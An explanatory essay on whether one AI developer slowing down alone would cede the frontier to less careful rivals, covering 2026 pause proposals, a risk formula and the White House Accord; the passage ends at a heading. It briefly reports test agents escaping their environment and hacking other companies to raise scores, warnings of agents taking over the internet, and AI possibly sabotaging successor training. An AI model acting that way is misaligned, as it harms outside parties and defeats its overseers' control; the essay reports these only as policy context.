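# Would a Unilateral AI Slowdown Hand the Frontier to Less Careful Developers?

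## What a unilateral slowdown is and who the rivals are

A unilateral slowdown in artificial intelligence is a decision by one developer or state to delay or limit its most advanced work while others remain free to continue. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced such a decision on 30 November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first stage of building it, in which it learns from a vast body of text, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic wanted the time mainly to secure the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. No incident had forced the decision. The company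 may extend the delay if the work is not good enough by January, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese laboratories had no obligation to wait as well.

The rival argument is that a careful developer's unilateral slowdown raises total risk, because less careful rivals take its place. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay, calls a full stop "infeasible and undesirable", and the first reason it gives is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, had already argued more generally that if one developer paused for safety while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The usual counter-proposal is a joint slowdown,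 in which several developers or states limit their work under a shared rule. Both the argument and the counter-proposal concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

### Halting, pacing and withholding

Developers who say they are slowing down may be doing very different things. A halt stops the training of new frontier models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, asked for a temporary halt in 2023. Under its proposal, described in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), laboratories would train nothing larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for six months, while other research and existing products continued. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues for a broader pause that covers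 AI research and development itself. The United States would use this pause to seek a deal with China.

A slower pace is a weaker measure than a halt. Training continues, but developers take longer over each step so that safety work and outside checks can keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls this "pacing" and says explicitly that it does not mean halting. Some critics object that anything short of a halt is inadequate. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and argues that the driver has to stop because braking to 50 does not remove the danger. After reading Amodei's November proposals, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, revised the reduced speed in his analogy from 50 to 85 km/h.

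Pausing one stage of AI development may not slow the whole process much. Anthropic continued its other research while it paused pretraining, so Lifland expects the pause to delay dangerous capabilities by only a few days. OpenAI's pause in August 2026, which The Rundown AI described, affected a different stage, reinforcement learning, in which a pretrained model learns by trial and reward to solve problems and write code. Outsiders also struggle to tell restraint from an ordinary gap in the schedule. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and moved its chips to the later stages. People had similar doubts about the six-month pause of 2023. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander's survey of that year's arguments,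 most people thought the companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway.

A developer can instead delay a release, finishing the model but keeping it from the public. Anthropic was doing this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos, a model able to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Withholding a model protects outsiders from its misuse and stops competitors from distilling it, which means training their own models on its answers. It does not make the developer less capable. The company can still use the model internally to design the next one, so the frontier may move quickly while the public sees nothing new. Internal use has its own dangers, and Anthropic's policy lists the possibility that AI systems at work inside an AI company could sabotage the training of their successors.

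Amodei's proposed "waiting period" would instead bar a developer, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a markedly stronger new model to improve future ones. The developer could in principle sell the model throughout that period. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself.

These differences matter to the rival argument because only measures that slow a developer's own progress reduce its lead, the number of months it is ahead of a named rival. The argument therefore applies fully to a halt, less to a slower pace, and hardly at all to a withheld release, except through the revenue the developer gives up.

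### One company or one state

A company can restrain only itself. Its nearest competitors work under the same laws and, according to Amodei, are rarely more than a few months away. A state can bind every developer on its territory at once, so only foreign rivals remain. It also has tools that companies lack. Participants in the 2023 debate that Astral Codex Ten surveyed expected governments to enforce a pause at home by monitoring high-performance chips, and to press other countries by refusing to export such chips to them. A state can also treat its companies differently. Parekh (2026) recounts in *'All Together Now' in AI* that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's.

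A slowdown can be joint among companies but unilateral among countries, so anyone who argues against slowing down alone needs to specify who would be acting alone. Amodei's September plan had three steps. In the first, Anthropic would act alone by admitting outside evaluators with access much like an employee's. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes it hard for competitors to coordinate. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments. If the second step succeeded and the third failed, Anthropic and OpenAI would be in a joint slowdown, but the democracies would be in a unilateral one with respect to China.

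Some promises fall between the two because they depend on what rivals do. Anthropic's policy commits it to delay development as needed in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparably capable model, it will wait until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes its lead is significant. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained its own risks, it will wait until it matches them. The policy includes no such commitment for when a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is the situation the rival argument is about. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions by single companies.

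### Three kinds of rival

"Less careful" can mean at least four things. A developer may have weaker safeguards against misuse, so that its models help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It may do less work on alignment. It may secure its weights poorly, so that others get its models without its permission. Or it may intend to use its models for worse purposes. A developer can have some of these faults without the others. For example, it could protect its weights well and still neglect alignment.

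The nearest rivals of any American developer are the other American companies. Anthropic's are chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. These companies sell similar products to similar customers, so critics usually accuse a rival of testing less, protecting less or being slower to hold a model back, rather than of intending worse uses. The rival argument depends on there being a careful developer whose place is worth keeping, and people disagree about which American company that is. In August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI paused some of its work because its upcoming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down. By November Anthropic was the one delaying, but that same month, Nolan reports, a coalition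 organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls even the standard that Anthropic holds up for others to follow "woefully inadequate".

The worry about China starts with how its government might use AI. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, notes that in the summer of 2026 Amodei again warned of authoritarian governments building more powerful models than the United States. The Chinese laboratories and the state behind them are separate rivals. A laboratory might test its models as thoroughly as any in California and still answer to a government whose plans are the problem. Another might have harmless commercial aims but skimp on safeguards because it is short of staff or chips. Comparing Chinese developers on safety therefore requires evidence about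 the developers themselves, beyond what is known of the state's intentions.

The last group is the people who build on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. They include students, start-ups, criminals and governments. Anyone who downloads the weights can train away the safeguards and undo the original developer's alignment work, and security against theft no longer helps once the weights are public. This group overlaps with the Chinese one, because Chinese laboratories publish many of the strongest open-weight models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American companies and officials fear these models are closing the gap and putting advanced capabilities beyond anyone's control. But the users can be anywhere, and most of them are not competing for the lead, since they start from whatever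 a developer has chosen to publish. They are much more a reason to fear misuse than to fear being overtaken. They are also the hardest group to bring into a joint slowdown, which could reach them only through the developers who publish the weights.

### Two feared outcomes

People in this dispute often conflate two fears. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot stop them. A small-scale warning came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that agents in a cybersecurity test had broken out of their closed environment, got onto the internet and hacked at least two other companies to raise their scores, Axios reported. Amodei wrote in September that agents with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, using a network of hijacked computers. He added that similar but less severe incidents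 had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

The other fear is that an authoritarian government or some other reckless group will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to dominate everyone else. That group could be domestic. Quintin Pope, a contributor to the 2023 debate, thought the biggest threat from AI was that it would centralise power in the hands of dictators or corporations.

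A rival can pose a greater risk of losing control of AI without posing a greater risk of using it to dominate others, and the reverse is also possible. The risk of losing control depends on how well a developer trains and monitors its systems and whether it will stop when something looks wrong. Its nationality and politics matter only as far as they affect these things, so a hasty company in San Francisco is as dangerous in this respect as a hasty one in Beijing. Good alignment work can even increase the risk of domination, because a system that reliably obeys is more useful to a dictator. A Chinese laboratory might therefore match Anthropic in every technical precaution and still be the rival that Amodei most wants to keep from winning, while an American competitor might be careless with its models and pose little threat of tyranny. Someone who mainly fears loss of control needs to know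 whether each rival would be more careless than the developer that slowed down, while someone who mainly fears domination will care more about who would hold the power.

### From the 2023 letter to "pacing"

The 2023 open letter called for a collective pause. In the wording that DW quotes, it was to be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and failing that, governments were to impose a moratorium. When critics objected that other countries would catch up, the Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for that. By autumn the organisers of the debate that Astral Codex Ten surveyed could find nobody to defend a simple six-month pause, partly because the companies that cared most about safety would be the most likely to obey it. Amodei now says that slowing down made little sense then, since the models were too weak to teach anyone much about alignment. In February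 2026 Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to pause if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. Semafor reported that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". On 4 June, however, the company called for a globally coordinated way to pause, and within days OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed, according to The Decoder. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The signatories wrote that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, so they were turning to governments because of the same problem critics had raised in 2023. Amodei's first essay followed in September, and by Parekh's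 account the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed it within a day, though Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had already dissented. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed "common limits" on training, which developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) pointed out that the two companies' figures on the proposed measure were not directly comparable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that the proposed measure had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

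## The case against slowing down alone

Anyone who makes the rival argument is committed to four claims:

1. Rivals will continue. If they stopped too, the slowdown would be joint in effect, whether or not anyone had signed an agreement.
2. They will catch up before the time gained has paid off. A developer that is eight months ahead and needs six months for its safety work can do the work and still lead.
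3. They are more dangerous at the front than the developer they replace. If they are just as careful, a change of leader makes nobody less safe.
4. The careful developer's restraint does not lower total risk enough to compensate. Slowing down makes its own systems safer, and that gain may be larger than the harm a worse leader would do.

The argument fails if any of these premises is false. In its strongest form, it requires the careful developer to be safer than whoever would take its place, but not to be safe in absolute terms. It also allows the developer to slow down, as long as it keeps enough of a lead that no worse developer overtakes it.

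Anthropic applied this reasoning in its policy of February 2026, which separates the measures it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do from a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry. The company says it "cannot commit" to following the second set unilaterally. It also argues that responsible developers who fell behind would lose their ability to do safety research. Much of that research consists of studying the newest models, so a company that has stopped building them has less to study. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared, with one developer pausing while careless ones kept training, had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

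Restraint can also change who remains in the field. During the first debate about a pause, Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, warned in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that compliance with a badly designed rule could become an "honor system". People worried about the risks would drop out of AI development while others raced ahead, and protective measures would fall further behind capabilities. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

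His objection applies more to voluntary restraint and rules that are easy to evade than to a firm law in a single country. He would have chosen a global pause if it were up to him. He also thought, with very low confidence, that a US moratorium on training runs above a set amount of compute would probably be good if Congress passed it with broad public support, even before other countries showed any sign of joining. He thought it would signal to them how serious the threat was. He guessed that a pause by executive order, unevenly enforced and likely to lapse with the next change of government, would be bad.

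### Saving the lead for later

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead over rivals gives a country time to work on safety. He expects AI systems to take over AI research and rapidly improve to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. During that period, developers would face new safety problems and might have to pause for six months, or move much of their compute from building stronger systems to aligning the ones they had. A country with a "healthy lead" could "cash in" some of it to do this. Aschenbrenner thinks a two-year lead would leave room for such a delay, but with only a two-month lead the United States would have no room for one and would race through for fear of China doing the same.

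He calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that by the time both governments took AI seriously enough to negotiate, they would also see that a few months' delay could leave them behind for good. Under the arms control of the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building some more gained little. He thinks an agreement to stop short of superintelligence would be more like disarming to nearly zero, because a secret crash programme could give the side that cheated a decisive advantage. He would therefore have the democracies wait to negotiate until it was clear that they would reach superintelligence first. They would then offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

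Amodei made a similar argument in an interview with ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology. He said that if the United States and China were level at every stage, it would be rational for both to keep advancing AI because its economic and military value was so great. He thought only very strong evidence of danger might stop them.

Aschenbrenner's version of the argument is about countries and applies much less to a single company. If Anthropic stopped while OpenAI and Google continued, the American lead over China would barely change, since it would shrink only if the United States as a whole slowed down. His argument also depends on American laboratories keeping their work secret. He wrote that their poor security made it trivial for China to infiltrate them, and that someone could pass on the essential recipe for a model in a one-hour call. If China stole an AI system able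 to do AI research, it could use the system to speed up its own progress, and move faster still by taking less care. If he is right, faster American development does little to preserve the lead, and time spent securing the laboratories may preserve more of it.

It is also unclear whether anyone who built up a lead would ever use it to slow down. The reasons for keeping a lead get stronger as AI becomes more powerful. A government that will not give up two months of its lead today, when the systems are weaker, may be even less willing to give up six when it believes military dominance is at stake. Aschenbrenner's plan requires leaders to race for years on the grounds that falling behind would be fatal, and then to choose to wait at the most tense moment.

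### Pausing too early

Carl Shulman, who researches the consequences of advanced AI, made a similar argument about political will. In an interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours, soon after the October 2023 US executive order on AI, he explained why he had not signed the 2023 letter. He argued that a pause does the most good when AI is powerful and changing fast, especially when it is automating AI research. At that point, it could matter enormously whether developers had two years or two months to align a system. Governments would also find it easier to act, because they would have clear evidence of what AI could do. An early pause, especially a voluntary one, may use up the political will needed for a later one.

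The heads of several leading laboratories had signed a statement that AI posed a risk of extinction, though they had not signed the pause letter. Shulman argued that if only the companies that accepted the statement paused, those least concerned about extinction would gain ground. The same would happen between states, particularly if the pause covered only training and others could still build chip factories and data centres. He thought a binding international deal on the pace of AI might be the best outcome, followed by a race between large blocs in which the leader was far enough ahead to spend six or twelve months on safety. A close race among companies might be the worst.

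The part of this argument about timing is weaker now. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, but he now believed that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent the time on alignment. If he is right, the time for which Shulman wanted to save a pause has come or is close. Shulman's other objection, that those who slow down voluntarily lose ground to the least concerned, is as strong as before.

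Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the same 2023 debate, feared that it would lead to a sudden jump in AI abilities. In Astral Codex Ten's explanation, a ban on large training runs might slow the search for better algorithms very slightly, but it would not slow the improvement of chips at all. When the ban ended, companies would rush to train on the better hardware, and abilities that would have come gradually would arrive all at once. Developers would lose the chance to find and fix faults in simpler systems first.

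How much this matters depends on the length of the pause. Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. At that rate, it would rise by about 15 per cent during a six-month pause and sixteenfold during a ten-year pause. The worry also applies more to a joint pause than to a unilateral one, because when one company stops and the others continue, the frontier still advances gradually and only the company that stopped has to catch up in one jump.

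### Pulling others up from the front

The first of Amodei's two arguments for staying ahead concerns companies. He believes a responsible developer can start a "Race to the Top", in which others copy its safety techniques, match its practices to recruit good people, and face a public that knows more about the risks. In November 2026 he wrote that this works better for the leading company, which "can pull others upward with more force". He describes the aim as making other developers safer, which does not require Anthropic to finish before them, and he denied that it means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI".

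His other argument, that authoritarian states must not build AI first, does depend on who gets there first. He explained this fear in a January essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted at length. He wrote that China is second only to the United States in AI, is the country most likely to overtake it, and has an autocratic government that already runs a high-tech surveillance state. "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," he added. He named AI companies themselves as the next tier of risk, since they control the data centres, know best how to use the models and have daily contact with enormous numbers of people. In a May paper on US–Chinese competition, Anthropic stated the principle that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI.

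Amodei's denial therefore applies better to his dealings with OpenAI or Google than to China. Even so, he does not conclude that the United States should go as fast as possible. In September he said that not building AI would leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic argued in its May paper that the democracies' lead rests on compute, and that their main task is to avoid squandering it. That supports keeping chips from China, but does not by itself justify training the next model sooner. Mowshowitz tells people who raise China as an objection that there are other ways to hold China back, and that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Amodei accepts that the wrong state must not get there first, but he denies that a moderate slowdown would let that happen.

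The argument about companies is weaker than the one about states. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company that is not in the lead can still drive a race to the top, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz objects that by running at the front, Anthropic pushes its competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that it could do much of the good from second place. If he is right, Anthropic would lose only part of its influence by slowing down, and would take some pressure off other developers.

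### Regulation and the American lead

The US government's version of the argument is that American rules will hold back American companies while Chinese companies carry on. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) oppose this view and collect several statements of it in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The Trump administration has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race, and the president has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as capable people.

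Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want a lead partly because it would leave time for safety. The slogan that whoever wins AI wins includes no such condition. It implies that any month spent on testing is lost time, and that it makes no difference how careful the leader is. The government has not entirely followed this reasoning, since it temporarily withdrew Anthropic's best models in June 2026.

The claim that regulation loses the race also depends on how much regulation would slow development. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would change the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. This is one blogger's estimate, and it does not cover a unilateral halt. The post notes that most people who want a full pause want a mutual one. But a government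 can require a great deal of testing and reporting without coming near the kind of slowdown that is said to hand the lead to rivals.

### When slowing down backfires

The four claims come down to a comparison of two risks, which a little algebra makes exact. Suppose that one careful developer and one rival are competing to build a very powerful system, and that whoever arrives first determines what happens. The careful developer arrives first with probability w and, if it does, causes a catastrophe with probability c. If the rival arrives first, it causes one with probability r. The total risk is then

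wc + (1 − w)r.

Slowing down lowers the careful developer's chance of arriving first to w' and its own risk to c'. The total becomes

w'c' + (1 − w')r.

Subtracting the first total from the second and rearranging shows that slowing down raises total risk when

(w − w')(r − c') > w(c − c').

The left side is the risk added by falling behind, which is the chance of arriving first that passes to the rival, times how much more dangerous the rival is than the developer that slowed down. The right side is the risk removed by taking care, which is the developer's original chance of arriving first, times the reduction in its own risk.

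In an invented example, the careful developer has a 70 per cent chance of arriving first and a 10 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe if it does. Slowing down cuts the chance to 50 per cent and the risk to 5 per cent. If the rival arrives first whenever the careful developer doesn't, and its risk of causing a catastrophe is r, slowing down changes the total risk from 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3r to 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5r. The total rises only if r is above 22.5 per cent, which means the rival must be more than 2.25 times as dangerous as the careful developer was before it slowed down. With r at 20 per cent, slowing down reduces the total risk from 13 to 12.5 per cent, but with r at 30 per cent, it raises the total from 16 to 17.5 per cent.

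The threshold changes a lot when the other numbers change. Each row below starts from the same 70 per cent chance and 10 per cent risk.

| Chance of arriving first after slowing | Own risk after slowing | Slowing backfires if the rival's risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 5% | 75% |
| 50% | 5% | 22.5% |
| 30% | 5% | 13.75% |
| 50% | 9% | 12.5% |

A developer that loses little ground by slowing down should nearly always do so, provided the extra time makes it safer. This is another form of Aschenbrenner's case for a long lead. A developer that gains little safety from waiting should be much more reluctant, which was Amodei's view of the 2023 pause. The threshold is never below c, the careful developer's risk before it slowed down, so the argument against slowing down alone works only if the rival's risk is higher than c.

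Nobody has reliable figures for any of the formula's five quantities. The formula also simplifies the contest. There are several rivals, so r should be their average risk, weighted by how much each gains from the slowdown. Suppose the careful developer gives up 20 points, of which 15 go to another American company with a risk of 12 per cent and 5 go to a developer with a risk of 40 per cent. The weighted average is 19 per cent, which is below the threshold, so slowing down still reduces the total risk even though one rival is four times as dangerous as the careful developer was.

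A single figure for catastrophe also combines loss of control with domination, so two people who fear different outcomes may give the same rival very different values of r. The danger continues after the first system arrives, because a careless developer in second place can still do great harm unless the leader uses its own systems to prevent it, as Amodei hopes a careful leader would. Finally, the formula describes one choice, whereas Shulman worried that a pause now might rule out a more useful pause later.

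The most serious omission is that r may depend on what the leader does. If Amodei is right about the race to the top, rivals are safer when Anthropic leads, and slowing down does more harm than the formula shows. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's speed pushes the others to go faster, r could fall when Anthropic slows down. Small changes in r can reverse the result. In the example with r at 30 per cent, slowing down reduces the total risk after all if it brings the rival's risk below 27 per cent. In the example with r at 20 per cent, the slowdown becomes a mistake if the rival sees the pause as its opening, cuts corners and raises its own risk above 21 per cent.

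## The case for slowing down together

Someone can accept every premise of the rival argument and still want AI development to slow down. If the problem with stopping alone is that careless developers move ahead, a rule that also slows them solves it. Amodei and the employees who signed the July letter reason this way.

### Why refusing to stop alone can be sincere

The invented example of a careful developer and its rival also covers a joint slowdown. When the careful developer slowed down alone, its own risk fell from 10 to 5 per cent, but total risk rose from 16 to 17.5 per cent because the rival, whose risk was 30 per cent, became more likely to arrive first. If both slow down equally, their chances of arriving first stay the same. Total risk then falls to 12.5 per cent even if the rival wastes the extra time, and to 9.5 per cent if the rival uses it to cut its own risk to 20 per cent.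 If only the rival slows down, cutting its risk to 20 per cent and raising the careful developer's chance of arriving first from 70 to 90 per cent, total risk is 11 per cent.

| Total risk | Rival continues | Rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer continues | 16% | 11% |
| Careful developer slows down | 17.5% | 9.5% |

With these figures, a developer that cares only about total risk should do whatever its rival does. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side will hold back if it is sure the other will too. Such a developer can, without hypocrisy, refuse to stop alone and still call for a common rule, because the same figures support both.

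Money can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by continuing whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint slowdown to a race. In the example, a company that continues while its rival waits adds only 1.5 points to total risk. If both companies value first place more than that, each will want the other to slow down while it carries on. They then need penalties as well as proof that the other has slowed down, whereas companies in an assurance game mainly need the proof.

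### What "we will if they do" leaves open

Unlike a unilateral promise, a conditional promise to slow down binds a developer only once its rivals have met the condition. The developer therefore loses no ground by making the promise, but it is also free to continue in the meantime. Two developers who each promise to slow down if the other does may both continue, since they keep their promises whether both slow down or neither does. They need something to trigger both promises at once, such as a date, an event or an announcement by someone they both trust. They also have to agree on which developers to include and what counts as slowing down.

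In 2023 *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed that developers pause together when one of them discovers a dangerous ability in a frontier model. Developers would test their models for such abilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to develop a biological weapon. A developer whose model failed a test would stop training it and tell the others, who would stop work on similar models. Everyone would also hold back related research and restrict access to similar models already on the market. That would rule out publishing the weights of frontier models, since nobody can recall published weights. Work would resume only after the developers had studied the problem, added precautions and met a safety threshold.

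The scheme could rest on public pressure alone, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor or a law. In each version, a developer that finds something alarming in its own model has less reason to keep quiet, because its competitors would have to stop too. But Alaga and Schuett expected some developers to skip the tests, because testing takes time and companies want to release models quickly. To address this, they suggested whistleblower programmes, or an outside body with the right to read documents and interview staff. They did not settle how dangerous an ability must be to trigger a pause, or how similar another model must be to fall under it. Developers would fight over both points, because they determine who has to stop.

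### Who would have to act

The 2026 proposals differ on who should move first. Amodei's September plan has three steps, starting with companies and ending with governments. In the first step, companies would admit evaluators to check that they kept their safety promises, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei asked governments to make the other companies match Anthropic's commitment, and he regards the evaluators as the main way to verify any later promise about pace. In his November version of the third step, the United States would keep its export controls while seeking a deal with China.

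By November Amodei was asking for legislation, and he outlined five principles for a law on frontier AI: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI), and pacing of the frontier in general. If Congress passed such a law, companies would no longer need to trust one another's promises, because the same duties would bind them all. He wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. He added, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes with approval, that obeying the law should not shield a company from lawsuits over harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care.

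In their letter, the employees look to Washington to move first, as does Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which published its own Plan A in July. In *AISN #83*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe a campaign called Team Human that is trying to create public demand for an international agreement to slow AI.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk were among the executives who backed Amodei's September essay. Within days the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, had gathered its experts' reactions to what it called "new commitments" from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and others in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). But a chief executive can welcome a common rule without giving anything up until the rule exists.

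The international part of the plan soon met resistance. At the start of October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had refused to cooperate, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. The refusal was not complete, since Amodei later praised the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help the two governments handle an accident, but it would not slow AI development in either country.

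### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). The company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests.

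The document itself bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes it at length. The companies committed themselves to four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
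2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that the company deals with the problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. They set no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments and no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI. Mascellino reports that Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

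The Accord is therefore a joint commitment to safety practices but not a joint slowdown. It makes every company responsible for "its own technology", and no company's duties depend on what another does. A developer that promised to slow down if its rivals did could not use the Accord's audits to check whether they had. Each company's auditors report to a committee of its own board, and the companies did not promise to show the results to competitors or to the government.

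Amodei wrote in November that the Accord "advocated similar steps" to his plan for embedded evaluators. The resemblance is loose, because an outside auditor who assesses a company's controls may see much less than an evaluator who works among its staff all year. The Accord could still be useful groundwork, since auditors who know a company's systems would be well placed to check compliance with a speed limit if Congress ever passed one.

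The signatories and the White House disagreed about how much they had finished. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei stressed the Accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg also called it a start, and one that "the whole industry could come to". The Accord could be that broad because it did not require a slower pace. Huang had dissented from Amodei's call to slow down earlier in the month, and he could sign without changing his mind.

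### Competition law

Companies that agree to hold back their products may break the law, even if their reasons are good. Competition authorities distrust agreements between rivals to limit output, because cartels use them to raise prices. Alaga and Schuett singled out antitrust law as an obstacle to coordinated pausing, and Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. A cautious developer can therefore stop alone, which the rival argument warns against, but may not be allowed to agree with its competitors that they will all stop.

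A shared auditor could reduce the antitrust problem. In this version of coordinated pausing, the auditor would test several developers' models and alert all of them when one failed. Each developer would sign its own contract with the auditor, so the companies would have less need to negotiate with one another. Alaga and Schuett thought this might avoid some antitrust concerns, though not necessarily all. A law requiring the pause would be a firmer basis, so the antitrust problem is itself a reason to take the matter to Congress.

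### Companies setting their own pace

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei is sincere but should not be the one to set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and that Amodei's worries did not stop him from preparing to take the company public. He thinks the proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company will revise them if they get in its way.

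This objection has some merit. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a rule that slows everyone equally also keeps everyone in their present order, which suits a leader better than a company trying to catch up. But that doesn't make the rule a bad one. In the example above, total risk fell because the careful developer kept its place. The objection matters more for details such as what the rule measures and whom it exempts, because these could give a company an advantage unrelated to safety.

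Karpf's criticism of the embedded evaluators is harder to answer. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can fine them heavily. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic's backers pay them as much as Anthropic's engineers earn, he argues, they are hardly independent. If they earn a fifth as much for similar work at the next desk, they will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. He expects a relationship like the one between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop its fraud.

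In effect, Karpf believes that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where promises mean little without penalties. Amodei's November principles partly address this concern, since they would legally require evaluators and audits, but they do not address his complaint that the industry is drafting its own rules. Karpf would rather existing regulators act, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

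### When "only if everyone does" becomes an excuse

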